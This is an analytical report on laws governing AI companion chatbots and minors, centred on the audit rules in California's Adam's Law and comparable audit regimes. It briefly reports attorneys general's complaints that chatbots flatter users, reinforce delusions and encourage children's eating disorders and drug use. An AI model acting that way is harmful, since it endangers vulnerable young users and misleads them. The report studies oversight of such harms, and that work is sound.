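The GUARD Act, proposed in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors. According to the bill's text as reproduced by BillSponsor, it would also create new criminal offences, and asking for a birth date would not count as a sufficient age check. The bill would require disclosures about what users are talking to, but these would not help users judge how safely the chatbot answers.

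The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and provide that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing for systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale, a category that does not easily cover a dangerous answer to one suicidal teenager. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring very large platforms and search engines to publish reports on their risk assessments and audits, but it applies to a chatbot only if the service qualifies as one of these.

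Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services must assess risks to children and keep a written record, which the regulator, Ofcom, can demand. The largest services must also publish a summary. The Act, as passed in 2023, was designed for search engines and services where users see each other's content, so it is poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot. In November 2026, a group of MPs and peers called for product-style checks on chatbots.

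In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent four companion-chatbot companies legal notices requiring them to explain how they protect children from harms including self-harm. In China, draft rules from December 2025 would require large providers of humanlike chatbots to submit security assessments to provincial regulators.

| Law or proposal | What companies must disclose | Who receives it |
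| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam's Law | High-level child safety policy | The public |
| SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts data |
| New York's 2025 law | Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Users |
| New York's S9051 | No test results or safety policy | Nobody |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Notices about the chatbot | Users |
| EU AI Act | Documentation of model tests | AI Office, on request |
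| UK Online Safety Act | Records of risk assessments; summaries from the largest services | Ofcom; the public |
| Australian notices | Answers about protecting children | eSafety |
| Chinese draft rules | Security assessments from large providers | Provincial regulators |

None of these rules requires companies to publish failure rates for self-harm, substance use or eating disorders. When companies disclose test results at all, they generally disclose them to a regulator.

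### Demands for more

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the owner of Character.AI. Much of the letter concerned chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions, but it also described parents' reports of chatbots encouraging eating disorders and telling children to experiment with drugs and alcohol.

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit publicly to releasing safety test results before each product launch. They wanted regulators to have access to independent audits and child safety assessments. They also wanted outside researchers to be able to test products before release and publish without the company's approval. Their other requests were for public incident logs and notices to users who had been exposed to harmful answers. The letter was a request, so a company could ignore it without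 breaking any law.

Adam's Law requires operators to assess new products before release and eventually undergo audits, but it does not require them to publish results or give outside researchers access. If results were published before launch, parents could use them to decide whether to let a child use the product. Without common reporting rules, though, a company could publish only its best scores.

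The Center for Countering Digital Hate has called for transparency reports and access to red-team logs. A transparency report shows what the company chose to count, while a log can also show tests whose results the company did not publish.

Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, wanted Adam's Law to protect users of all ages, as SB 243 does.

### Industry objections and the replies

A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft of SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. The coalition warned that making companies publish confidential internal analyses could discourage candour and invite lawsuits. This concern is reasonable for written assessments, in which employees might speculate about everything that could go wrong. But the committee's summary of that draft lists only the child safety policy as a document operators had to publish. The argument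 is also weaker against publishing counts of failures, which don't reveal what employees speculated.

TechNet objected that legislators had no evidence about whether SB 243 was working, since its reports would not begin until July 2027. Waiting for those reports would not have helped much, because they will give the number of referrals operators issued, which can't show whether the law is preventing dangerous answers. TechNet's complaint about overlapping rules was stronger, and the final law removes some of the overlap by deleting SB 243's provisions on known minors.

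Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said annual assessments and audits would burden them disproportionately. A fiscal analysis of an earlier version of SB 1119 cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide, and many of their operators probably have no safety team. The signed law dropped the annual cycle and lets one assessment cover comparable chatbots. It does not exempt small companies from the assessment, which is sensible because a company's small size does not make its app safer for children. Some tests, such as VERA-MH, are cheap, but a full assessment would cost much more.

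CCIA (2026), another technology trade group, asked Hochul to veto S9051 because companies could not tell in advance what its vague terms prohibited. Some of the wording it criticised came from an earlier version of the bill, but the final version is still vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) praised the bill because it was written by lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates rather than by the companies it regulates, and counted more than 300 mental health practitioners among its supporters. Their support shows that clinicians care about the problem the bill addresses, but it does not help companies determine when a friendly reply becomes flattery.

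### Can a state compel these disclosures?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts are fairly lenient towards required commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial public interest. Other requirements to speak can face strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

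In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked key parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, misinformation and extremism. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary warned that the draft of SB 243 might raise the same problem by making operators count conversations about suicide. But it also said that the draft, unlike the earlier law, did not ask companies for opinions on political speech, and that preventing suicide is clearly a compelling interest. SB 243 now counts referrals, which are the operator's own actions, and this should make the rule easier to defend.

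Another 2024 decision by the same court, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, involved a requirement closer to that of Adam's Law. The court upheld an injunction against a California requirement that companies assess whether their online services could expose children to harmful content. An operator could argue that Adam's Law likewise forces it to give an opinion about harmful speech. California could reply that operators are assessing their own product instead of other people's posts, and that they do not have to give the state the assessment. A duty to publish the assessment would make the law more useful to parents but easier to challenge, because it would weaken the second reply.

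If a state required companies to publish test results, the main dispute would probably be over who defines harm. Whether a chatbot named a hotline is a factual question, but a company or a doctor might disagree with the state's judgment of whether advice on safer injecting was harmful. Letting every company use its own definition would reduce the legal risk but make the results impossible to compare. A state could instead require companies to report counts of a few narrowly defined failures, such as giving a child usable instructions for a potentially fatal act.

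Besides the reports, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected to SB 243's requirement for a suicide protocol, arguing that it regulates speech by its content and is too vague about what counts as a sufficient protocol. It also opposed the required warning that chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors, which it said was based on the assumption that all chatbots pose risks. The final law keeps both the protocol and the warning.

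Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee gave a broader reply in their analysis of SB 1119. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, they argued that an AI has no free-speech rights of its own, so the state can restrict what it generates when it operates without human direction. They also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 case about social media, that constitutional protection may weaken as an algorithm's choices become less connected to a person's. This reasoning may help defend limits on a chatbot's answers, but it does not resolve the objection to compelled reports, because a company's employees write them and the company has free-speech rights.

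### When a safety claim misleads

Consumer-protection law can apply to a safety claim even where no law requires the company to publish its tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim at the time it makes the claim. If a company promised to alert parents within an hour but knew that most alerts never arrived, its test records could be evidence of deception.

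A vague promise such as "We take safety seriously" is harder to challenge because it contains nothing a regulator can measure, so a cautious company may protect itself by saying less. Adam's Law partly counters this by requiring operators to describe particular protections and keep the descriptions accurate. This gives regulators statements to check, even though the policy contains no results.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing a company of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's parent, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The answers go to the agency, which may publish only a general report or nothing.

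CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The reported requests are broad enough to include tests on self-harm, but the FTC may not have asked for them.

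States have similar powers under their own consumer-protection laws, and the eight states suing OpenAI rely on them, Levy reports. In California, Adam's Law bars private plaintiffs, but not public prosecutors, from using a breach of it as the basis for a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law. A court would have to decide whether a parent who relied on a false child safety policy could sue over the false statement itself.

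## How California's audits are scheduled and structured

Adam's Law requires operators that admit children to undergo a child safety audit by an independent third party (Section 21814). The auditor will read the operator's risk assessment, which the public cannot see. As late as July 2026, California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Legislators had cut audits from at least three earlier bills, including SB 243, and the governor had vetoed another bill that once contained them.

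### Who needs an audit, and when

An operator whose chatbot is already available must complete its first audit by 1 January 2029. A company that launches its first chatbot after that date must complete the audit before the launch. Audits then follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows that the modification increases the risk to children. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and an audit done under another law counts if its scope is substantially similar.

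Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt. Because the threshold is based on revenue and not on how many children use the chatbot, a large retailer with a little-used chatbot could need an audit while a startup with a million teenage users would not. If the new owner of Character.AI let children use it again, it would probably be exempt too, judging by the auction price.

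The exemption may cover many of the products that most need checking. Brewster and colleagues found companion products much worse than general assistants at recognising that a teenager needed further care, and general assistants mostly come from large companies. Exempt operators must still assess risks and follow the law's other safety rules, but no auditor will check whether they do.

The law sets no separate audit deadline for a company that loses its exemption. If an operator's revenue first passes $500 million in 2029, the section applies to it in 2030, a year after the deadline for first audits. All remaining smaller operators lose their exemption on 1 January 2032, also after that deadline. A cautious company would finish an audit before losing its exemption, and a court might have to decide how long a company has if it doesn't.

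### Two versions of the same section

Adam's Law contains two versions of section 21814 because the rules for auditors depended on a separate bill, AB 1405. The first applies if AB 1405 does not take effect by 1 January 2027, and the second applies if it does.

AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 178, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Under the rule in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600*, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period from its enactment. For AB 1405 that period ends on 8 December 2026, so the statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California State Assembly calendar lists the same date for all bills enacted by 2 October. That date is the last day that satisfies the condition for the second version, so the second version should apply. AB 1405's main duties do not begin until 2029, but the condition depends on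 when the statute takes effect.

The official digest printed above the text of Adam's Law describes a lead auditor who certifies the results under penalty of perjury, but only the first version includes that requirement. The second version also omits the first one's rules on independence and competence, and AB 1405 supplies a different set.

| Subject | First version | Second version, with AB 1405 |
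| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Payment that depends on the result | Banned | No explicit ban |
| Auditing one's own work | No explicit ban | Banned |
| Former employees of the operator | No explicit rule | Must wait 12 months if they had a material role in what the audit covers |
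| Taking a job with the operator | No explicit rule | Banned while taking part in the audit |
| Conflicts of interest | Listed in the report | No duty to list them |
| Limits of the audit | Report gives the methods and the information reviewed | Report describes what the auditor did not assess and any gaps in evidence or access |
| Signature | Certifies the results under penalty of perjury | States that the audit followed AB 1405 |

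AB 1405 is stricter in some respects. It would bar a consultancy that designed an operator's crisis protocol from later auditing it. An auditor who saw no transcripts would have to disclose that gap if it was material, which the first version does not clearly require. AB 1405 also protects employees of audit firms who report misconduct.

The clearest weakening is the loss of the first version's perjury clause, under which an auditor who knowingly certified false results would have risked prosecution. Under AB 1405, the state can remove the auditor from its register, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. The general rule on independence probably prohibits a bonus for a clean report, but a prosecutor would have to argue that it does. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for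 12 months after the audit. The final text allows it as soon as the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes for a job a reason to be lenient.

Licensed accountants who register can satisfy AB 1405's rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards.

### Registration opens on the day the audits are due

AB 1405 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that day, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Adam's Law defines a child safety audit in closely matching terms, so auditors will normally have to register before conducting one. The first child safety audits are due on the same day.

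Operators that meet the deadline will therefore have their first audits done before registration is compulsory, and perhaps before it is possible. AB 1405's independence rules apply only to registered auditors, and the second version of section 21814 has none of its own. For unregistered auditors in the first round, the only protection left in Adam's Law is the word "independent" in its definition of the audit, which the law does not explain. Accountants would still have their profession's standards, but a technical laboratory or a consultancy might have none. The agency could narrow this gap by opening the registry early in 2028.

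If an operator's audit is unfinished at the end of 2028, only a registered auditor can continue it, but the agency does not have to issue registration numbers until 1 January. A backlog of applications could leave the operator with no one who can lawfully finish the audit.

One clause of AB 1405 may prevent this. It provides that the act does not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by a statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". If those are the dates in 2029 when auditors' duties begin, section 21814 becomes operative first and the clause protects its audits from delay. But read literally, "otherwise affect" could also permanently exempt child safety audits from AB 1405's independence rules, which would defeat the purpose of having a second version. If "effective dates" instead means 1 January 2027, both laws start on the same day and the clause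 does not protect the audits.

A court might choose a narrower reading, in which the lack of a registry does not excuse a late audit but registered auditors must still follow the rules. The agency can adopt regulations, and legislators have two years to fix the wording. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have started registering auditors in January 2027, two years before the first audits were due.

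### What the auditor reads and reports

The auditor has a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. The operator must keep that documentation while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. The operator can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The section does not expressly give the auditor access to the chatbot's internal settings, to employees or to users' conversations, although an auditor could argue that transcripts are necessary documentation.

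The report must describe:

- the operator's policies for meeting each requirement of Adam's Law
- the measures it took against risks to children, with documentation of the tests of how well they worked
- its internal controls for the crisis protocol, default settings, harmful answers and children's data
- any material departures from the law, and the reasons for them
- the senior staff responsible for the controls, and whether they have enough authority

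AB 1405 adds the results, the evidence for them and, where appropriate, steps that would fix each deficiency.

This is mainly a process audit. The auditor documents the tests that the operator ran, and the law does not require the auditor to send the chatbot any messages. If an operator reports that its chatbot gave dangerous dieting advice in two of 200 test conversations, the auditor can check that the test took place, that the records support the count and that somebody acted on the two failures. The auditor would not have to write new questions, although the choice of questions can determine the result. GPT-5.2, for example, looked safe on RAND's most dangerous suicide questions but much less so on the *Fake Friend* prompts. An accurate report based only on the first test could therefore mislead readers about the chatbot's safety.

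The law does not prevent an auditor from doing more. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, and an auditor might decide that it needs to test the product to judge those measures. The operator would then have to agree to the testing and pay for it.

The list of contents closely resembles one in an Illinois bill, SB 315, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in its July analysis. That bill covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models and also sets its threshold at $500 million. Focusing on procedures makes some sense for such risks, since an auditor cannot safely stage a catastrophe to see how a company responds. That focus is harder to justify for a chatbot's answers to a suicidal teenager, which an outsider can test cheaply with a tool such as VERA-MH.

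### Who sees the findings

The auditor gives the report to the operator, which prepares two summaries. The operator sends the first to the Attorney General within 30 business days, and it must cover the five subjects listed above. A responsible officer attests that it is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The operator posts the second on its website within 90 days of receiving the report. This summary must describe the results of the auditor's assessment at a high level, and the law sets no other requirements for its content. A few sentences stating that the auditor found suitable policies in place might be enough.

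The state routinely receives the company's summary of the audit findings, although Sen. Steve Padilla's office, in *A Victory for Children* (2026), described the audits as having "findings submitted to the California Attorney General". The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the law does not define, and the operator then has another 30 business days to hand it over. The operator can black out trade secrets and private information if it explains why. The report stays confidential, but the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law.

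The best evidence of cause may be in the report itself, which the Attorney General has not read. The summary must include any material departures from the law, so an honest one would help. Without one, the office would have to rely on complaints, lawsuits or outsiders' tests.

The public might be able to obtain the state's summary as well. California's Public Records Act lets anyone request documents that a state agency holds, with exceptions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) explains that the April draft exempted audit reports to protect proprietary information. The final law makes a "child safety audit report" confidential, but that clause does not mention the summary. A journalist could therefore argue that the summary is public, and the operator would probably reply that it contains proprietary information too.

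### A calendar for one operator

Larkfield is an invented company with $2 billion in annual revenue. Its chatbot is open to teenagers and was on the market before 2029. The events in the table are fictional, but the deadlines follow the second version of section 21814.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 December 2028 | Larkfield receives its first audit report, a month before the deadline |
| 17 January 2029 | Summary due to the Attorney General |
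| 1 March 2029 | Summary due on Larkfield's website |
| April 2029 | Larkfield switches to a new model. Its risk assessment finds no increase in risk to children, so it releases the update without an audit |
| June 2029 | Larkfield plans a memory feature for users aged 16 and 17. Its assessment finds a higher risk that the chatbot will reinforce disordered eating, so it needs an audit first. It receives the report on 4 June and releases the feature the next day |
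| Mid-July 2029 | Summary of the second audit due to the Attorney General |
| 2 September 2029 | Summary of the second audit due on the website |
| 1 December 2030 | Next routine audit due |

The calculation of the January date excludes weekends, Christmas Day, New Year's Day and Martin Luther King Jr. Day. If it excludes only weekends, the summary is due on 12 January.

Larkfield has to complete the June audit before releasing the memory feature, but section 21814 does not require a favourable result. If the auditor found serious faults, releasing the feature anyway could break other parts of Adam's Law, and the Attorney General could sue. Teenagers could start using the feature on 5 June, but the public summary is not due until September, so parents might not learn of the faults for almost three months.

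It is also unclear whether the June audit restarts the two-year period. The law requires audits "every two years" from the initial audit, which suggests that the next one is due in December 2030. An operator might argue that the period restarts with the June audit and that the next one is not due until June 2031.

### The operator decides whether an update needs an audit

In April, Larkfield itself decided whether the new model was a substantial modification and whether it increased the risk. If it had found an increase, it would have had to pay for an audit and delay the release. Even an honest company can miss an increase if its test is small.

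Suppose the new model gives harmful answers to 8% of questions and the old one gave them to 4%. If Larkfield asks each model 100 separate questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.6 percentage points, so it could truthfully report no clear increase. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 2.1 points and the increase is clear. The law sets no minimum number of questions, so Larkfield could run the smaller test, which costs less and is less likely to lead to an audit.

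A series of small changes can go undetected in the same way. If six updates each add half a percentage point, the rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 5%. A test with 1,000 questions would probably miss each increase but would detect the total. The law does not specify whether an operator should compare an update with the previous version or with the last one an auditor examined. It also does not specify whether the operator should measure the risk before or after adding new safeguards.

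The next routine audit offers some protection, because the auditor can review the assessments made since the last one. But that review could come two years after a bad decision, and chatbots change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 by 17 November 2026. In those 15 months it released at least nine numbered versions and also substantially changed GPT-5 without renumbering it. At that pace, about a dozen new versions would appear between routine audits. The company's own assessment determines whether an auditor examines any of them before release.

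Legislators could reduce this dependence by setting fixed triggers for audits. For example, they could require an audit whenever a new model replaces the last one audited, or whenever failures on a standard set of questions rise by a stated amount.

### How the requirements changed

The drafts from spring and early summer 2026 gave the state a much larger role. The Attorney General would have written rules on who could be an auditor, how auditors should assess compliance and what their reports should contain. The table compares those drafts with the second version of the enacted section.

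| Subject | Drafts, April to June 2026 | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First audit | Within 180 days of the Attorney General's rules, which were due by 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before some updates |
| Rules for auditors | Written by the Attorney General | Supplied by AB 1405 |
| What the state receives | Full report | Operator's summary, with the full report only for cause |
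| What researchers receive | Anonymised, aggregated data, and in some cases reports under confidentiality agreements | Nothing beyond the public summary |
| Who tells the public | Attorney General, in an annual report | Each operator, on its own website |

If the Attorney General had issued the rules on the last permitted day, the first audits would have been due by 29 June 2028, and five rounds in total by the end of 2032. The enacted schedule requires two routine audits of a large operator in the same period.

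The Attorney General's report would also have let readers compare companies. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists the report's planned contents, including a summary of each audit, common deficiencies, compliance rates and new risks to children. Under the enacted law, a parent comparing five chatbots will have to find five summaries, each written by the audited company.

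Cost may be one reason for the change. The Senate Committee on Appropriations expected significant one-time costs for writing the rules and major annual costs for the public report. The enacted version shifts that work to operators and to an agency that can charge auditors a registration fee. In July, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had also suggested aligning the audits with AB 1405 and with another bill, SB 813. The final law improves on the annual schedule in one respect, by requiring an audit before an operator releases an update it considers riskier.

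OpenAI and Common Sense Media also included audits in a ballot measure they proposed early in 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the measure covered age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy and enforcement as well, and SB 1119 sought to build on its framework. The committee does not describe the measure's audit terms, so it is unclear from its account which of the bill's audit rules came from the measure.

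Opponents of the measure objected to its terms and to how it was made. An open letter of 18 March urged Californians to oppose OpenAI writing its own regulations. The advocacy group Children Now wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then put the measure on hold, and supporters and opponents of SB 1119 told the committee they preferred the ordinary legislative process. OpenAI would have been subject to the audits its own measure proposed, which was a good reason for legislators to examine the terms themselves.

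### Arguments over the audits

A coalition of trade groups set out the main case against the audits in the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). The coalition argued that auditors need clear standards and that none exist for judging how a product affects children. It said that even academics who have spent their careers on the question disagree, so an auditing firm would be far outside its expertise.

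The enacted audit covers narrow questions, such as whether the operator has a crisis protocol and whether time limits are on by default. An auditor can answer these without settling whether chatbots harm children's mental health. The objection has more force for vaguer requirements, such as the rule against praise that is "disproportionate to the context", on which two competent auditors could easily disagree.

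The coalition also warned about cost, writing that companies audited under European law had spent millions of dollars on outside fees and that each audit began as soon as the last one ended. TechNet added that outside audits expose sensitive technical information and do not necessarily make products safer than thorough internal testing does. The longer audit cycle partly addresses the concern about cost, and the limits on copying and note-taking partly address the concern about exposing technical information. But in comparing audits with internal testing, TechNet overlooks a main purpose of an audit, which is to let outsiders know whether the internal testing was thorough.

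Industry groups had a better point about the shortage of auditors. Several of them called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, duties of confidentiality, clear standards and consequences for misconduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. AB 1405 provides part of that framework, but it requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and it does not require anyone to write a standard for child safety audits. The Attorney General's rules would have filled that gap, but the coalition opposed giving the office such broad authority.

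The coalition also objected to sharing audit reports with academics and advocacy groups, citing business secrets and possible conflicts of interest. Those risks are real for full reports but much weaker for the anonymised, aggregated data that the drafts also offered. Legislators removed both provisions.

Supporters of the bill valued the parts that were later removed. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy praised its "robust oversight and enforcement framework", including auditing standards written by the Attorney General. Children Now and the AI safety campaign group Encode supported the bill but wanted it to be stronger. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective would support it only if it added parts of New York's law. Prosecutors can enforce that law's bans without waiting for an auditor.

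Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked for audits every two years instead of annually, and legislators adopted the change. The longer cycle gives operators time to correct faults before the next audit and puts less strain on the small supply of auditors. It works well for policies that change slowly, such as who is responsible for child safety. Two years is too long for the model itself unless the audits before risky updates happen on time.

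### Independent verification organisations

SB 813, which the governor signed on the same day as AB 1405, creates a higher status for some auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has recognised as expert in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing how to assess them. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. An IVO must remain independent of the companies it assesses and may not accept payment that depends on its results.

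*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, confirms that the scheme is voluntary. No operator has to hire an IVO, for a child safety audit or anything else. An operator could choose one, but from 2029 the IVO must also be a registered auditor.

That choice could matter most in 2028. The criteria for IVOs are due a year before the registry, so if the agency recognises some organisations promptly, operators could hire them for the first round of audits. An IVO would have to follow independence rules that section 21814 lacks, including the ban on payment by results. It would also be better placed than an ordinary auditor to test the chatbot itself, since the agency would have recognised it for assessing risk.

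An earlier draft of SB 813 would have helped more by creating a state commission to write two levels of standard, one for complying with state law and one for systems that go well beyond it and achieve "demonstrable outcomes". The first could have specified what child safety auditors should check, and the second could have supported outcome audits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law replaced the commission with working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. They will help the agency identify standards, but the agency does not have to produce one for chatbots that children use.

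Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called the two laws a first step. OpenAI said in a statement published that day, also cited by CIO Dive, that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but saw California's laws as progress.

SB 813 gives companies a practical reason to seek a demanding audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. An operator could use the audit to show that it had taken care, but a family could also use it to show that the operator knew about a fault and released the chatbot anyway.

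## What experiments and past audit regimes show

The first audits under Adam's Law are not due until 1 January 2029, so nobody knows yet how well they will work. Governments have already required outside audits of factories, hiring software and social media, and researchers have studied what those auditors did.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who measures emissions on three visits and reports them to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report.

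*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules did little. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more.

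| | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the reform itself rather than from more honest firms joining.

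The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading was only slightly too high.

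Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they call both figures tentative.

### What would carry over to chatbots

Random assignment and central payment would be the easiest parts to copy. California's Government Operations Agency will keep a register of auditors. It could draw a name from the register and pay the auditor from a fund that operators contribute to, although current law does not provide for this. The draw would need a pool of competent auditors. Otherwise, the agency might assign an operator a firm that had never examined a chatbot. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn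 a client's business, so a chatbot auditor might stay with an operator for two audits.

Back-checks would be harder for chatbots. Two laboratories can measure dust in the same way, but a harmful-response rate depends on the questions and on the definition of harm. A second laboratory would have to test the same version of the chatbot with the same prompts and scoring rules, and use a large enough sample. Suppose the auditor reports a 3% failure rate and the back-check finds 8%. If each tested 500 separate prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 prompts each, the margin is about 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

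California most clearly lacks the link between auditing and punishment. Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' readings, while California's Attorney General will routinely receive only a summary written by the operator, so even a scrupulous auditor would put less pressure on a chatbot company than on a Gujarat textile plant.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Enforcement began in July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices.

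These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because employers have substantial discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the law applies to a tool that "substantially assists" a hiring or promotion decision. If an employer posts nothing, outsiders can't tell from its website whether it has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

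The city's enforcement agency also had trouble telling the difference. The State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The agency examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*.

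Applicants often do not know that software screened them, so complaints could not fill the gap. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a study with Cornell University and Data & Society, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

Adam's Law has the same weakness in its rule on updates, because the operator decides whether an update needs an extra audit. If no operator publishes an extra audit in 2029, the public will not know whether every update was safe or companies chose not to look for problems. Legislators could require operators to file a short notice with the supporting test results whenever they decide against an extra audit. The Attorney General could then check a sample of these notices.

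Routine audits are less prone to this problem because they have fixed dates. A company could still claim that its product is not a companion chatbot or does not admit children. A public list of the operators that must be audited, with due dates, would at least let people see when a report is missing.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

Companies have less say in whether they need an audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must then have an independent audit every year and publish the report.

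Nineteen services published the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of those audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first round with the second, which covered 23 services.

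| Auditors' opinions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it audits these platforms and so has an interest in the system's reputation. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall verdict in the second round. Auditors also followed no consistent rule in reaching these verdicts. X received no negative opinion on any single duty but a negative verdict overall, because the Commission had so many investigations open against it. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall verdict.

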